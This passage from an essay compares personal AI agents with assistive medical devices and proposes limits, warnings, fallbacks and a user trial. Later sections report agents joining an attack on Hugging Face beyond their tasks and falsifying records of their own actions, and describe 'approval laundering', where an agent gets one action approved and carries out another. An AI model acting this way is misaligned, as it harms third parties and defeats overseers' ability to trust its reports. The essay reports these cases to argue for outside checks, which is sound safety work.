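The translator could ask her agent to keep at least £2,000 in the account and to pay every bill on time. Both goals are easy to measure, but they can conflict. If the balance is £2,500 and an £800 invoice falls due, the agent must either let the balance fall below £2,000 or pay late. She can rank the goals in advance or tell the agent to ask her when they conflict. She should also put limits, such as no single payment above £1,000, in software that the agent can't change, rather than giving them to the agent as goals to work towards.

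A short monthly report would show her the effects of her settings, for example that the reserve delayed two payments and cost £12 in late fees. Vaguer goals are riskier, because an agent told to keep clients happy might offer them discounts. An insulin algorithm can surprise its user in far fewer ways, because it can act only through insulin.

### A warning in unfamiliar conditions

This proposal has the weakest support from the device evidence. Implant users may not notice when a scene classifier mistakes noise for speech, but none of the implant trials tested whether a warning would help. Thomas and colleagues' gripper had a light that showed when automatic gripping was available, but their experiment did not test the light's effect separately.

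An agent's warnings to its user should be based on facts that ordinary software can check, such as a new payee, changed bank details, an amount far above the usual one, or an incoming email that contains instructions to pay. The agent's own confidence is a poor basis for warnings because the user needs to be warned when the agent is confident but wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings when it is not.

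Such a warning has to stay rare. The translator's agent sends something or makes a payment about 1,000 times in a working year. Suppose ten of these actions are seriously wrong, and the warning appears on eight of them and on 5% of the other 990. The translator would then see 58 warnings a year, roughly one a week, and about one in seven would be real. If the warning appeared on 20% of the other 990, she would see about four a week, and only about one in 26 would be real. She might soon treat them the way some insulin users treat their night alarms.

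### A safe state

No single fallback is safe for every device. A prosthetic hand that loses its sensors should keep holding a hot drink but let go of a door that is swinging shut. A pump that stops delivering insulin protects its user from low glucose for a while but leads to high glucose later. These examples are based on how the devices work, and no trial described here compared fallbacks.

An email agent is easier, because doing nothing is usually safe for an hour or a day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent pause when the user does not answer a request. But a long pause can do harm. If the translator spends two weeks in hospital, her rent goes unpaid and her clients hear nothing. She could pay the rent by standing order, which would continue without the agent, much as basal insulin continues between meals. Her clients could get an automatic reply, and the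 agent could alert a person she has named before any deadline passes.

She may also have to do the work herself again, and may be out of practice, like the people who forgot to bolus after the fully closed-loop trial. An agent that stops should therefore leave her a plain list of unpaid bills, unsent drafts and promises it made in her name.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

The translator could start by approving each of the agent's actions, then give it more freedom as it proves reliable. Utah is testing this approach in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the state approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) and *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered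 prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026), which relies on the company's blog, agree on the outline but differ on the details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News, from the company |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews daily afterwards | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly |
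| After that | A physician checks a sample every week | A physician checks 10% every month, and every escalation or side effect |

ABC News reports that the company can move up a stage only with 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but the numbers of patients are small. If nothing goes wrong in n cases, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. That level of assurance may be tolerable for acne cream, but it would be a poor basis for letting an agent make payments, where one fraud in 200 could cancel out the benefit of the other payments.

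Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but physicians who see the AI's choice before deciding may accept one they would not have made on their own.

The pilot does limit what can go wrong, because the AI chooses only from preapproved treatments and handles neither severe acne nor oral medication. Reviewing its choices afterwards makes sense because a physician can still tell a patient to stop using a cream. The translator could review labels and perhaps routine replies in the same way, but later review would not suit payments, because if she learns on Friday that the agent paid a fraudster on Monday, the money has probably gone.

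Patients do not have to judge the AI's reliability by themselves. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output, requires all parties to sign any change to the company's plan, and allows the company to give data to state-vetted auditors. Stevens (2026) reports on the wider programme in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Independence matters because the first results of an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*), came from Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since begun an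 independent review.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, a legal question that is still open.

### Where the comparison fails

Nolla's AI is closer to an assistive device than the translator's agent is, because it treats one condition and chooses from a fixed list of options. An insulin algorithm has even fewer options, and a sensor soon shows whether glucose is in range. The translator's email agent can write anything to anyone, and a message's success may depend on what a client privately thought of it, so the translator gets slow and patchy feedback.

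The translator's agent can also harm other people. The decision rule counts only the user's losses, which is reasonable for a cochlear implant. But if the agent sends a client's confidential contract to the wrong address, the client suffers much of the harm. The translator might accept a risk that the client would refuse. D should therefore include other people's expected losses, and the translator is not the best person to estimate them.

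Another difference is that the agent can write its own request for approval. A pump displays a dose and a graph, whereas an agent can argue persuasively for a bad payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also cites work on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the agent carries out another. Separate software should take the payee and the amount from the transaction itself, show them to the translator, and execute only that transaction.

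Regulators oversee changes to the software in insulin pumps, but the company that provides an email agent can usually replace the underlying model overnight. The translator's months of experience with the old model may then mislead her about the new one.

Agents may act against their instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents, running in a cybersecurity test, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. Some also found ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Many of these agents had unintentionally received impossible tasks, so the incident does not show how often an email assistant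 would behave this way. But the device studies' findings about how trust grows all assume that users can learn when to trust a system by watching it. The incident undermines that assumption, because watching a system teaches this only if it behaves the same way unwatched and its records are true.

Some faults are also too rare for any one user to notice. A fault in one of every 10,000 emails and payments would affect the translator about once in ten years, but among a million users like her it would occur 100,000 times a year. Her trust could match everything she has seen and still be too high, so it cannot replace checks by people who see data from many users and can test the agent directly. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigations. Outside checks also have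 limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the data, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

### A test plan

A trial of the translator's agent should recruit people who will depend on it, such as sole traders without office help, or people whose sight or hand function makes email slow. Students with a test account, like able-bodied people wearing a prosthetic hand, can show whether the technology works but have little to lose when it fails. Half of 120 participants could approve all 50 actions a day, and the other half only the four that are irreversible and visible to others.

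The trial should last about 12 weeks, because new users of automated insulin systems often needed several weeks to settle in. Researchers should analyse the first month separately and follow up with everyone who stops using the agent. They could also switch the agent off for one day near the end to see whether people can still manage without it.

Once a week, the researchers would plant an error in an action that needs approval in both groups, such as a wrong amount, altered bank details, or a payment that completes a suspicious series of steps. The trial software would block the action before any message or money was sent. Participants would agree to this beforehand without knowing when it would happen. They should also receive some correct requests that look odd, so that the researchers can detect needless refusals.

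Twelve planted errors are too few to judge one person reliably. Someone who catches six of the 12 could have a true detection rate between about 21% and 79%. Planting many more would distort the trust the trial is meant to measure. In 12 weeks of daily use, a participant sees about 336 of the important requests. If 1% of these would be wrong anyway, the planted errors raise the share to about 4.5%, and a sensible participant will trust the agent less. The trial can therefore compare the two groups fairly well but should not be used to judge individuals.

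Researchers would also grade a mix of overridden and accepted actions without knowing which were which, and occasionally ask participants how likely the agent's next payment is to be correct. They should exclude the planted errors when they compare these estimates with the agent's record.

The agent should be retested after each model update, because users carry over their beliefs about the old version and revise them slowly. The provider could first run the new model on a fixed set of cases, including the planted errors that earlier versions mishandled. An outside evaluator should hold more cases that the provider has never seen. A smaller group of users would then spend two weeks with the new version and a fresh set of planted errors. If the new version handles changed bank details worse than the old one did, every payment should require approval again, however much users trust the agent.
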